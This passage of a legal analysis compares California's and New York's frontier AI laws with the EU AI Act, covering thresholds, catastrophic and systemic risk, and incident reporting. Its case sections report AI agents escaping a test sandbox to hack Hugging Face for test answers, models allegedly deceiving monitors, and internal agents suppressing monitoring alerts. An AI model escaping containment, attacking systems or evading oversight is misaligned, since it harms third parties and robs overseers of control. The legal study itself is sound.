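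The main exception is for systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The word "sole" makes the exception narrow. A model that staff use for research, office work and customer support would not qualify, but one that a lab built only to run experiments might. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers internal deployment outside this exception, but calls the matter an open question.

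Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes unreleased models. The question became pressing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

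### Whether the research exemption covers testing

That break-in and others like it happened during tests, so some lawyers have argued that the AI Act doesn't apply to them. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes, excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exemption in similar terms.

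Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says he also called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official disagreed about escapes, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

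The official's argument seems inconsistent with the Act's definitions. A company makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and breaking into another company's servers does not look like supply. A model can also affect the market without being placed on it.

The Commission has a better argument for models that the developer later releases. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The notification rule supports this, because a notice can be due before training ends. Since a provider's later versions count as the same model, testing an update could also mean testing a model already on the market. But these points don't apply to a model that the developer never releases, for which the Commission would have to rely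 on the arguments about internal use.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that opinion remains unsettled on how the AI Office can use its powers while a developer is still testing a model. That question may soon be formally tested. The AI Office has asked providers about their security, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it asked whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

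Even if Scannell is right about the Act, a framework that left out testing would fall short of the Code and the state laws. Signatories to the Code have already committed to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. The state laws have no research exemption for companies.

### Territorial reach and exemptions

New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The words "in part" make this broad. A model that runs on servers in Virginia and answers a customer in Manhattan is probably operating partly in New York, and so is an unreleased model that a remote employee uses from Brooklyn. To keep a model outside the law's scope, a developer would have to keep the model's customers, staff and servers out of the state.

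California's law has no such clause. A court would probably look for some connection with the state, such as training, staff or users there, but the law sets no threshold for how much is enough. A company that offers its model to Californians should assume that the law applies. A company with no link to California has a good argument that it isn't covered, but no provision settles the matter.

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It exempts the Empire AI consortium, through which New York research institutions share computing power, and its definition of a person leaves out government bodies. The university exemption matters because a big university could easily pass the $500 million revenue test, which counts tuition fees and hospital income as well as software sales. It wouldn't cover a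 New York university that sold access to its model, or a Massachusetts university whose model people used in New York. California's law has no such exemption, so a university there that trained a frontier model would have the same duties as a company.

### Five developers under the three laws

The developers in this table are invented. "Basic duties" are the short transparency report, incident reports and the ban on misleading statements. "Full duties" add the framework, the risk summaries and the other obligations of a large frontier developer.

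| Developer | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Largest training run (FLOP) | Where people use the model | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $6 billion in funding | $40 million | 3 × 10^26 | US and EU | Basic duties | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties, with possible relief under the Code |
| Retail group's AI subsidiary | $20 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 | In-house, in California and New York | Full duties, but no transparency report until it deploys the model | Same as California, plus registration | None |
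| European developer | $800 million | 4 × 10^25 | US and EU | None | None | Systemic-risk duties |
| Established lab | $15 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Worldwide | Full duties | Full duties, plus registration | Systemic-risk duties |
| Asian developer | $900 million | 2 × 10^26 | Asia only; its terms exclude the EU | Unclear; full duties if the law reaches it | None | None |

The start-up needs a safety framework for the EU, but neither California nor New York requires one. If it publishes the framework, the states' ban on misleading statements applies to what it says about managing catastrophic risk, so it could break state law by describing safeguards it doesn't have.

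Small changes in the facts can change which duties apply to the other companies. If the retail subsidiary's model started running the group's online shop in France, the Commission could treat the model as essential to a service for third parties, and the systemic-risk duties would then apply. The European developer already has enough revenue to count as large, so it would owe the full state duties as soon as it began a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If one of the Asian developer's customers brought the model into the EU inside a product, the customer would become the provider.

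### Alternatives to the revenue test

Two proposals from mid-2026 would also consider how much a company spends on AI. One is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has since changed. Under the July version, a frontier developer was large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Both figures included affiliates and covered the preceding 36 months. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending were "very large" and had further duties.

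The other proposal came from Anthropic (2026), which would itself have duties under such a law. The proposal would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Both proposals would treat the start-up differently from the state laws. It spends $2.5 billion a year, so it meets Anthropic's test. It would also count as large under the July bill once its revenue over three years passed $50 million. A lab that had spent $3 billion but had no revenue would meet Anthropic's test, which requires either revenue or spending, but would not be covered by the bill, which required both.

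The retail subsidiary would no longer be covered under either Anthropic's test or the bill. If it spends $300 million a year on AI and sells none, it is below Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds, and its $900 million over three years is below the bill's minimum. Anthropic's test would cover the European developer if most of its $800 million in revenue comes from AI, but only because the compute threshold is lower. The test would not cover an efficient developer with $400 million in AI revenue and $800 million in yearly spending, however large its model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

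Total revenue is the easiest of these figures to check, because companies already record it for their accounts and taxes. A spending test needs rules on whether to count items such as salaries, rented chips, and computing power that an investor supplies in place of cash. AI-derived revenue is even harder to measure when a company bundles AI into a search engine or office software. The company would have to decide how much of the revenue from each subscription or advertisement to attribute to AI, and an outsider could hardly check the answer. Anthropic would have little trouble calculating its own figure, because its business is selling AI.

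A revenue test reasonably spares companies that can't afford the paperwork, but a company that can spend $1 billion a year on AI can afford to write a safety framework. The best fix for the states would be to keep the $500 million test on total revenue and add a spending test, so that meeting either would be enough. That would cover the start-up and still cover the retail subsidiary, whose parent can easily pay for compliance. It would also fit California's aim of applying the definition to "well-resourced frontier developers".

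## What counts as catastrophic risk in California and New York

Most duties in the two state laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk", so a serious danger may create almost no duties under either law if it falls outside the definition.

New York took the definition from California. As the State of California enacted it, a catastrophic risk must have all of these elements:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
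- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or property damage or losses above $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

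Both laws' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude some public information, lawful federal activity and some harm involving other software. Neither law counts lost share value as property damage.

### Size of harm and kind of conduct

Many summaries give the casualty and damage figures but leave out the conduct. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson's bill summary on the news site CalMatters, says developers must test for cybercrime and biological weapons, but defines catastrophic risk by the figures alone. Even the synopsis in *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September 2025, describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

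Suppose a hospital's pharmacists rely on a frontier model to prepare a dosing table, and an error in the table kills 80 patients. The deaths meet the casualty threshold, but the event falls outside the definition because the model did none of the things the definition lists. If an AI agent broke into a bank without supervision and stole $40 million, its conduct would be on the list, but the loss would be far too small to meet the definition. The theft could still be evidence that a much larger one is foreseeable.

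In an earlier analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (16 July 2025), the committee justified the list of conduct by saying that each item would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. Its reasoning followed advice from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The group recommended concentrating on marginal risk, the danger that models add to what older technologies such as search engines already allow. That reasoning fits weapons and hacking better than assault or theft, which people have always been able to commit without expertise.

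### Foreseeable risk and material contribution

Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material" or sets a minimum probability. On an ordinary reading, a risk is foreseeable if a competent developer would anticipate it, and material if it is big enough to affect a decision. Each developer has to choose its own test for both terms and should write it into the framework. What counts as foreseeable also changes with the evidence. Now that OpenAI's test agents have broken into another company, in July 2026, a developer can hardly argue that an unsupervised cyberattack during testing is unforeseeable.

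The word "storage" means that the risk from stolen model weights is included. A developer that never releases a model but keeps it on a badly secured server could contribute to an attack by whoever steals it.

A model can contribute materially to a harm without being its only or main cause. The contribution is clearly material if a group without a virologist develops a weapon by relying on the model to work out why its experiments keep failing. The model contributes little if the group has its own virologist and laboratory and uses it to tidy up notes.

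### Counting the harm

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count toward the same total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold of "more than 50". Neither law defines a serious injury. Both laws treat casualties and property damage separately, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall short of both thresholds.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so it includes assets such as software and trade secrets. Lost business is harder to classify. If an attack shuts down a payment network for a week, shops' lost sales are not obviously damage to property. The July 2025 version of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", and the committee's September analysis kept that phrase in its commentary after legislators had removed it from the bill. A lawyer could cite the commentary to support a broad reading, but the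 enacted words carry more weight. A fall in share value clearly does not count. If an attack destroys $700 million of data and the victim's market value falls by $5 billion, only the $700 million counts.

The single-incident requirement can exclude harm that is very large in total. The July version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a court would probably treat the removal of the last two terms as deliberate. If unsupervised agents defrauded 100,000 people of $15,000 each over a year, the losses would total $1.5 billion. The July wording would have covered this as one scheme, but under the enacted wording the developer could argue that it was 100,000 separate incidents. A malicious software update that hits 5,000 companies on the same morning is much easier to describe as a single incident.

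Harm that builds up over many conversations is even less likely to qualify. At least eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that its chatbot coached people to kill themselves or others (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Even if more than 50 people had died, the deaths would be separate incidents, and such conversations do not fit any of the listed conduct well.

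### Weapons, unsupervised attacks and loss of control

Weapons help can meet the definition even when a person closely directs the model. The weapon must be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, so help with ordinary explosives doesn't count. The help must also be "expert-level", which could refer to the quality of the advice or to its effect in letting a novice do an expert's work. A framework should specify which of these its tests measure.

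Cyberattacks and crimes count only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If criminals used a model to write ransomware, then chose several hospitals as targets and launched the attack themselves, the attack would not fit the definition even if 60 patients died, because people directed it.

The July version of SB 53 would have covered AI-assisted cyberattacks, since it included any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Both committee analyses warn that hostile groups, including state-sponsored ones, could use AI to attack power grids. The findings at the start of SB 53 still mention AI-enabled hacking as a possible catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally, but that doesn't let them ignore the words about human oversight.

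Many real attacks will fall in between. An attacker might give an agent a list of targets and come back two days later, after the agent has found the flaws and broken in. A framework should treat this case as covered because nobody supervised the attack itself, though the developer could make the weaker argument that choosing the targets was meaningful intervention.

Evading control does not have to involve a crime. If a model escapes its developer's control and then starts a fire that kills 60 people, the risk qualifies even though arson is not one of the listed crimes. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's rules, probably does not count as evasion, because the text requires the model to evade control, and in a jailbreak the user gets around the rules.

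### The exclusions

Neither law counts a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information in a model's output that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion by showing only that another company's chatbot gives the same answers.

The words "similar form" also limit the exclusion. In the committee's example, a frontier model could take information about dangerous pathogens that a search engine could find and turn it into instructions for making one. A model that repeats a published protocol probably falls within the exclusion, but one that assembles a new protocol from scattered papers probably does not. The committee also described an MIT classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots wrote detailed protocols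 and helped find DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. Each fact may have been public, but an attacker would not have found them together in that form.

The government exclusion covers only lawful activity by the federal government, such as an authorised military operation, and not activity by state or foreign governments. The software exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. For example, harm from a failure in an airline's control software does not count if the model only drafted emails to passengers. The software exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

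### How the definition changed in 2025

Legislators rewrote most of the definition between July and September 2025.

| Element | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, without lost share value |
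| Event | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattack | Model conducts or assists in one | Model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Models | A large developer's foundation models | Frontier models only |
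| Exclusions | None in the definition | Public information, lawful federal activity, some harm involving other software |

The lower casualty figure is the only change in the table that clearly widened the definition. In July the committee defended the "high threshold" as a way to capture only the most dire situations. Its September analysis includes the new figure without explaining it, and does not list it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition.

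The amendments came out of discussions involving the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. When the outlet asked why legislators made the amendments and who edited individual lines, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said it was "unable to answer these questions". The lower figure may have been a concession to safety groups in return for narrower wording elsewhere, but this is a guess.

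The change probably matters less than the others, because a biological weapon that could kill 51 people could usually kill 101. New York's first text also set the figure at 100, and the legislature adopted California's figure when it replaced that text.

### Where the two statutes still differ

California and New York define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident identically, apart from formatting. The table lists the differences that affect how a developer describes or reports these risks. The rules on registration, territory and universities also differ.

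| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each item | "Describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each item |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
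| Incidents with smaller foundation models | Encourages reports | Silent |
| Disclosures beyond the minimum | Encourages them | Silent |
| Sharing reports with other agencies | Officials must "strongly consider" risks such as exposing trade secrets | The office "may consider" them |
| Using a federal reporting standard instead | Possible if the state designates one | Same, but the developer must also send the state a copy |
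| State's first yearly report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, then $3 million each |
| Private lawsuits | Only the attorney general can seek the penalty | The law creates no private right to sue |
| Blaming someone else for the harm | Silent | The law preserves this argument for large developers |
| Interpretation | Courts must read the act liberally | The office can make rules to implement the law |
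| Local rules on catastrophic risk | The act overrides those adopted since January 2025 | Silent |
| Whistleblowers | Separate chapter in the Labor Code | No equivalent |

New York's rulemaking power could also lead the same words to mean different things in the two states. Under the New York State Senate text, the office could try to explain "serious injury" or "meaningful human oversight" in a rule. It could not change the figure of 50 this way, because only the legislature can do that.

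### The whistleblower chapter's wider definition

SB 53 contains two definitions of catastrophic risk. The definition in the main chapter, in the Business and Professions Code, covers risks from frontier models. The whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, uses almost the same text but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", which has no compute threshold. The whistleblower chapter still applies only to employers that are frontier developers.

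Suppose a company has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another with 4 × 10^25. Its framework has to cover only the larger model. The whistleblower chapter can still protect an employee who works on safety incidents and reports that the smaller model could help someone build a biological weapon. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

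The chapters also define critical safety incidents differently. Unauthorised access to model weights counts in the main chapter only if it leads to death or bodily injury, while property damage or loss is enough in the whistleblower chapter. This affects who is protected, because the whistleblower chapter covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer whose job is to prevent thefts that would cause only financial loss has a stronger claim to be covered under the wider definition.

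The July version used "foundation model" throughout, so legislators may have left the older wording in the whistleblower chapter when they narrowed the rest. They may also have wanted broader protection for employees. A developer should use the wider definitions for its internal reporting channel, because a channel that accepts only concerns about frontier models could exclude reports that the law protects.

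### Critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk is something that might happen, while a critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report. Both laws recognise four kinds:

- **Compromised weights:** someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
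- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Compromised weights or a loss of control count as a reportable incident if even one person is injured, and the injury need not be serious. A theft of weights that injures nobody is not reportable, even if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the most capable model in the world. The July version would have required such a theft to be reported whether or not it caused harm. It also counted a loss of control that caused financial loss or damaged property rights, and deception that did not demonstrate any increase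 in catastrophic risk.

The laws are less clear about how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has materialised. The natural reading is that the harm must pass one of the two figures. Someone could argue that an attack with a biological weapon that killed ten people also counts, because it could have killed thousands. A developer would be wise to report such an attack without waiting for a court to settle the question.

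### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow these categories are. California alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents had escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI said publicly that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

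If the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways. It was a cyberattack apparently carried out without meaningful human supervision, and the agents evaded their developer's control. But nobody has reported any deaths, injuries or losses close to $1 billion, so it did not cause catastrophic harm. Without a death or injury, the categories for loss of control and compromised weights do not apply either.

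The remaining possibility is that the incident was reportable because the agents deceived OpenAI. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because the incident happened during a test of hacking ability, not one designed to see whether a model would deceive its developer. A coordinated attack on a real company is also good evidence of increased catastrophic risk, even though the damage was limited. But getting past a barrier is not necessarily deceptive. The agents would have had to do something like falsify logs or hide their activity from OpenAI's monitoring. California alleges in general terms that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If the evidence shows that the agents did this during the July attack, OpenAI had a reportable incident.

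A separate disclosure from early October may fit the category better. According to the state's complaint, as Boone describes it, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Suppressing an alert hides something from the developer, and these agents were in use rather than in a test. Whether this was a critical safety incident would depend on how much it showed about catastrophic risk.

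The Hugging Face attack would have been much easier to classify under the July 2025 version of the bill. That version required only a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, and Hugging Face could cite the access to its customers' data and the cost of responding. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the enacted law did not cover the attack and that Wiener considered this a mistake. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

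"Did not cover" is accurate for the reporting duty, unless there was deception, but too broad for the law as a whole, because a large developer must follow its own framework, including the part on in-house use. If it has promised to isolate its test agents and monitor them continuously but doesn't, it breaks the law even if no one is hurt.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026, but apparently not under SB 53. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute. Xinhua and the Associated Press describe the same two claims and don't mention SB 53. The state can prove either claim without proving a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident.

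The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, after assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 would not by itself have required OpenAI to report those incidents if they caused no injury and involved no deception. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

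The remedies may also explain the choice of law. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. But California also wants restitution, the surrender of profits, and court orders to end the alleged practices, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, and New York's law does the same.

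California could still use SB 53 in the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets a plaintiff prove one by showing that the defendant broke another statute. The state could argue that OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework or by misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A claim about misleading statements would depend on the main chapter's definition of catastrophic risk, but not on the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI could defend a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time, because SB 53 exempts such statements.

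## What counts as systemic risk in the European Union

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which it defines by their source, their effects and how far they can spread. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. The Code of Practice adds a procedure for finding these risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

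### The parts of the definition

The Act treats a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under Article 3(65), which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must have all of these features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
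- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

"Specific" is the hardest word to apply. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) considers three readings. The first treats a risk as a broad category such as cyberattacks, which makes almost nothing specific to the most advanced models, because older ones can help with cyberattacks too. The second only requires a risk to come from abilities that advanced models share with others, such as writing text, so almost everything qualifies. Under the third, a middle reading, a risk is specific if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models. The paper favours a broad definition but concludes that the Act supports the middle reading.

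Suppose an older model raises a group's chance of carrying out a biological attack from 1% to 1.2%, and a new model raises it to 4%. On the middle reading, the risk is specific to the new model's capabilities. If the older model also raised the chance to 4%, the risk would no longer be specific, although the new model would be just as dangerous.

Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its classification because it is no longer among the most advanced, even though people still use it in the same way. The European Commission's guidelines reduce this problem by comparing a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so it doesn't automatically lose its classification when a better model appears.

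The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, as they explain in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

The reference to the Union market can also be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, only economic effects count, so a provider would have to show how a loss of privacy or a distorted election affects trade. Hacker and colleagues argue for the broad reading, in which the market includes the legal order that governs it, including fundamental rights. The Code supports this reading, since it treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk partly because it could undermine democratic processes.

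The requirement concerns the risk, so past harm need not have happened in Europe. If a model helped someone poison a reservoir in Ohio, a provider that offers the model in Germany would have to consider the risk of a similar attack there, even though the Ohio attack itself might have little effect on the Union market.

The value chain is the companies that build on a model and their customers. If 3,000 recruitment tools use one model, a bias in that model can affect hiring through all of them. Hacker and colleagues contrast this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which addresses how harm spreads among a platform's users.

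They also object that the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of single models. The term comes from finance, where it means that one failure sets off others until the whole system breaks down. Many ordinary models acting together could cause such a breakdown. The Code partly answers this objection by directing providers to consider whether a risk can trigger others and whether a model might collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. But these duties apply only to the most advanced models.

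### Whether a model can be classified without posing such a risk

Article 51 determines which models carry the duties, but it doesn't repeat this definition. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) interprets the article literally and treats either condition as enough.

Hacker and colleagues disagree. They argue that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would be classified as risky just because it was capable.

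The recitals favour the simpler reading, that high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to count as presenting systemic risk. Under Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks" if it has such capabilities. The best argument for Hacker and colleagues' reading is Article 52(2), which lets a provider show that its model exceptionally "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks". If capabilities alone were enough, a provider could only dispute whether its model had them. The European Commission accepts that a model with high-impact capabilities may, in rare cases, pose no systemic risk.

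The two positions differ little in practice, because a capable model is classified unless the Commission agrees to exempt it, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The model in the example would therefore be classified despite its near-perfect safeguards, unless a court rejected the Commission's view. The Commission could also reject the argument that a model lacks capability in biology because its training data contained no biology, since the Code lists filtering training data among its safety mitigations. Anyone drafting a framework should assume that a model with high-impact capabilities is covered.

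The protein-design model ESM3 probably isn't classified as a model with systemic risk under the Act because it isn't general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it meets many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk. The paper cites Recital 110, which mentions lower barriers to weapons development, as a sign that lawmakers were thinking beyond language models.

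### The four risks that signatories must always assess

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists four "specified systemic risks" that signatories to the Code must identify for every covered model. Signatories therefore don't have to work out from Article 3(65) whether the most widely discussed dangers count as systemic risks.

| Risk | The Code's definition | What it includes |
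|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents" | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Causes such as misalignment, deception, self-replication and "power-seeking behaviour" |
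| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | Automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, and scaling up attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" |

The word "enabling" makes the Code's cyber definition broader than the one in California and New York, which excludes attacks that people direct themselves. The Code also covers attacks that people direct with a model's help, if the attacks are large and sophisticated.

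Loss of control doesn't require any particular harm, so a model that its developer can't reliably shut down presents this risk even if it has injured nobody. The Code's glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others" and gives the example of a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

Manipulation has no counterpart in the state definitions. It can target a whole electorate or a single person, such as a central bank governor, who is presumably a high-stakes decision-maker. An advertisement that persuades people to switch coffee brands reaches a large population, but it would hardly be a systemic risk.

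### How to find other risks

The four specified risks are a minimum. Measure 2.1 of the Code also requires signatories to look for others in three steps.

Providers begin by listing risks that might be systemic, using the five types in the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including major accidents and risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and economic security, as well as discrimination and the concentration of power. Providers must also consider incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.

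They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The Code calls three characteristics essential, and takes all of them from Article 3(65): the link to high-impact capabilities, the impact on the Union market and the ability to spread. Six others contribute:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
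- It can set off other risks.
- It is hard or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The possible sources of systemic risk include 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning and automating AI research, and 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias and making things up. Another 13 concern the model's setting, such as its number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

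Finally, the provider decides which of the listed risks are systemic. For example, a model might power companion apps, and some users might become emotionally dependent on it. The Code lists public mental health among its examples. The sources of the risk could include the model's ability to persuade and its number of users, and the apps carry the risk along the value chain. It is harder to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider can argue that it isn't if older models create as much dependence, but should treat the risk as systemic if a new model's better memory and more natural conversation make dependence far more common.

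Hacker and colleagues consider the Code weak on fundamental rights. Discrimination and false information are not among the four specified risks, so they depend on a provider finding them through this procedure. Their own analysis shows how differently such risks can come out:

- **Discrimination** qualifies, in their view, because more people use and trust the most advanced models, although research on whether larger models are more biased is mixed.
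- **False information** is doubtful, because advanced models make fewer mistakes. One study they cite found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. A provider could still count this risk if the remaining errors were more convincing.
- **Environmental damage** qualifies because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy.

Another provider could reasonably answer all three differently. But the report it sends to the AI Office on each model must describe how it identified the risks, so a framework should record which risks the provider considered and rejected, and why it rejected them.

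A company whose model is part of a very large online platform or search engine also has to consider the Digital Services Act, which uses the term "systemic risk" too and expressly includes effects on fundamental rights. According to Hacker and colleagues, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a company which manages its risks under that law has met the matching AI Act duties, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the platform law doesn't cover. The platform law probably doesn't cover the risk of a model helping someone make a nerve agent in a private chat, so such a company still needs an AI safety framework. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (2026) calls systemic risk "a new concept that still needs to be fully understood" under both laws.

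### Tiers and acceptance criteria

Each provider sets its own limits under the Code, whereas the state laws use a casualty figure. For every systemic risk it identifies, a signatory defines risk tiers, levels of danger described mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Where tiers don't suit a risk, a provider may use other acceptance criteria, except for the four specified risks. For discrimination, for example, it might set a maximum difference in error rates between groups of job applicants.

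The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm. It can do this in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or in numbers, such as a percentage and a sum in euros. It may use a casualty figure, but the Code doesn't supply one.

The Code also requires a safety margin, without fixing its size. Suppose a company tests how many novices can complete a plan for making a dangerous pathogen. Its second tier starts at 15% and its third at 40%. With the new model's help, 33% succeed, so the model appears to be in the second tier. But the company has set a margin of 10 percentage points because its tests may miss what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Adding the margin gives 43%, so the company must treat the model as third-tier and apply that tier's safeguards.

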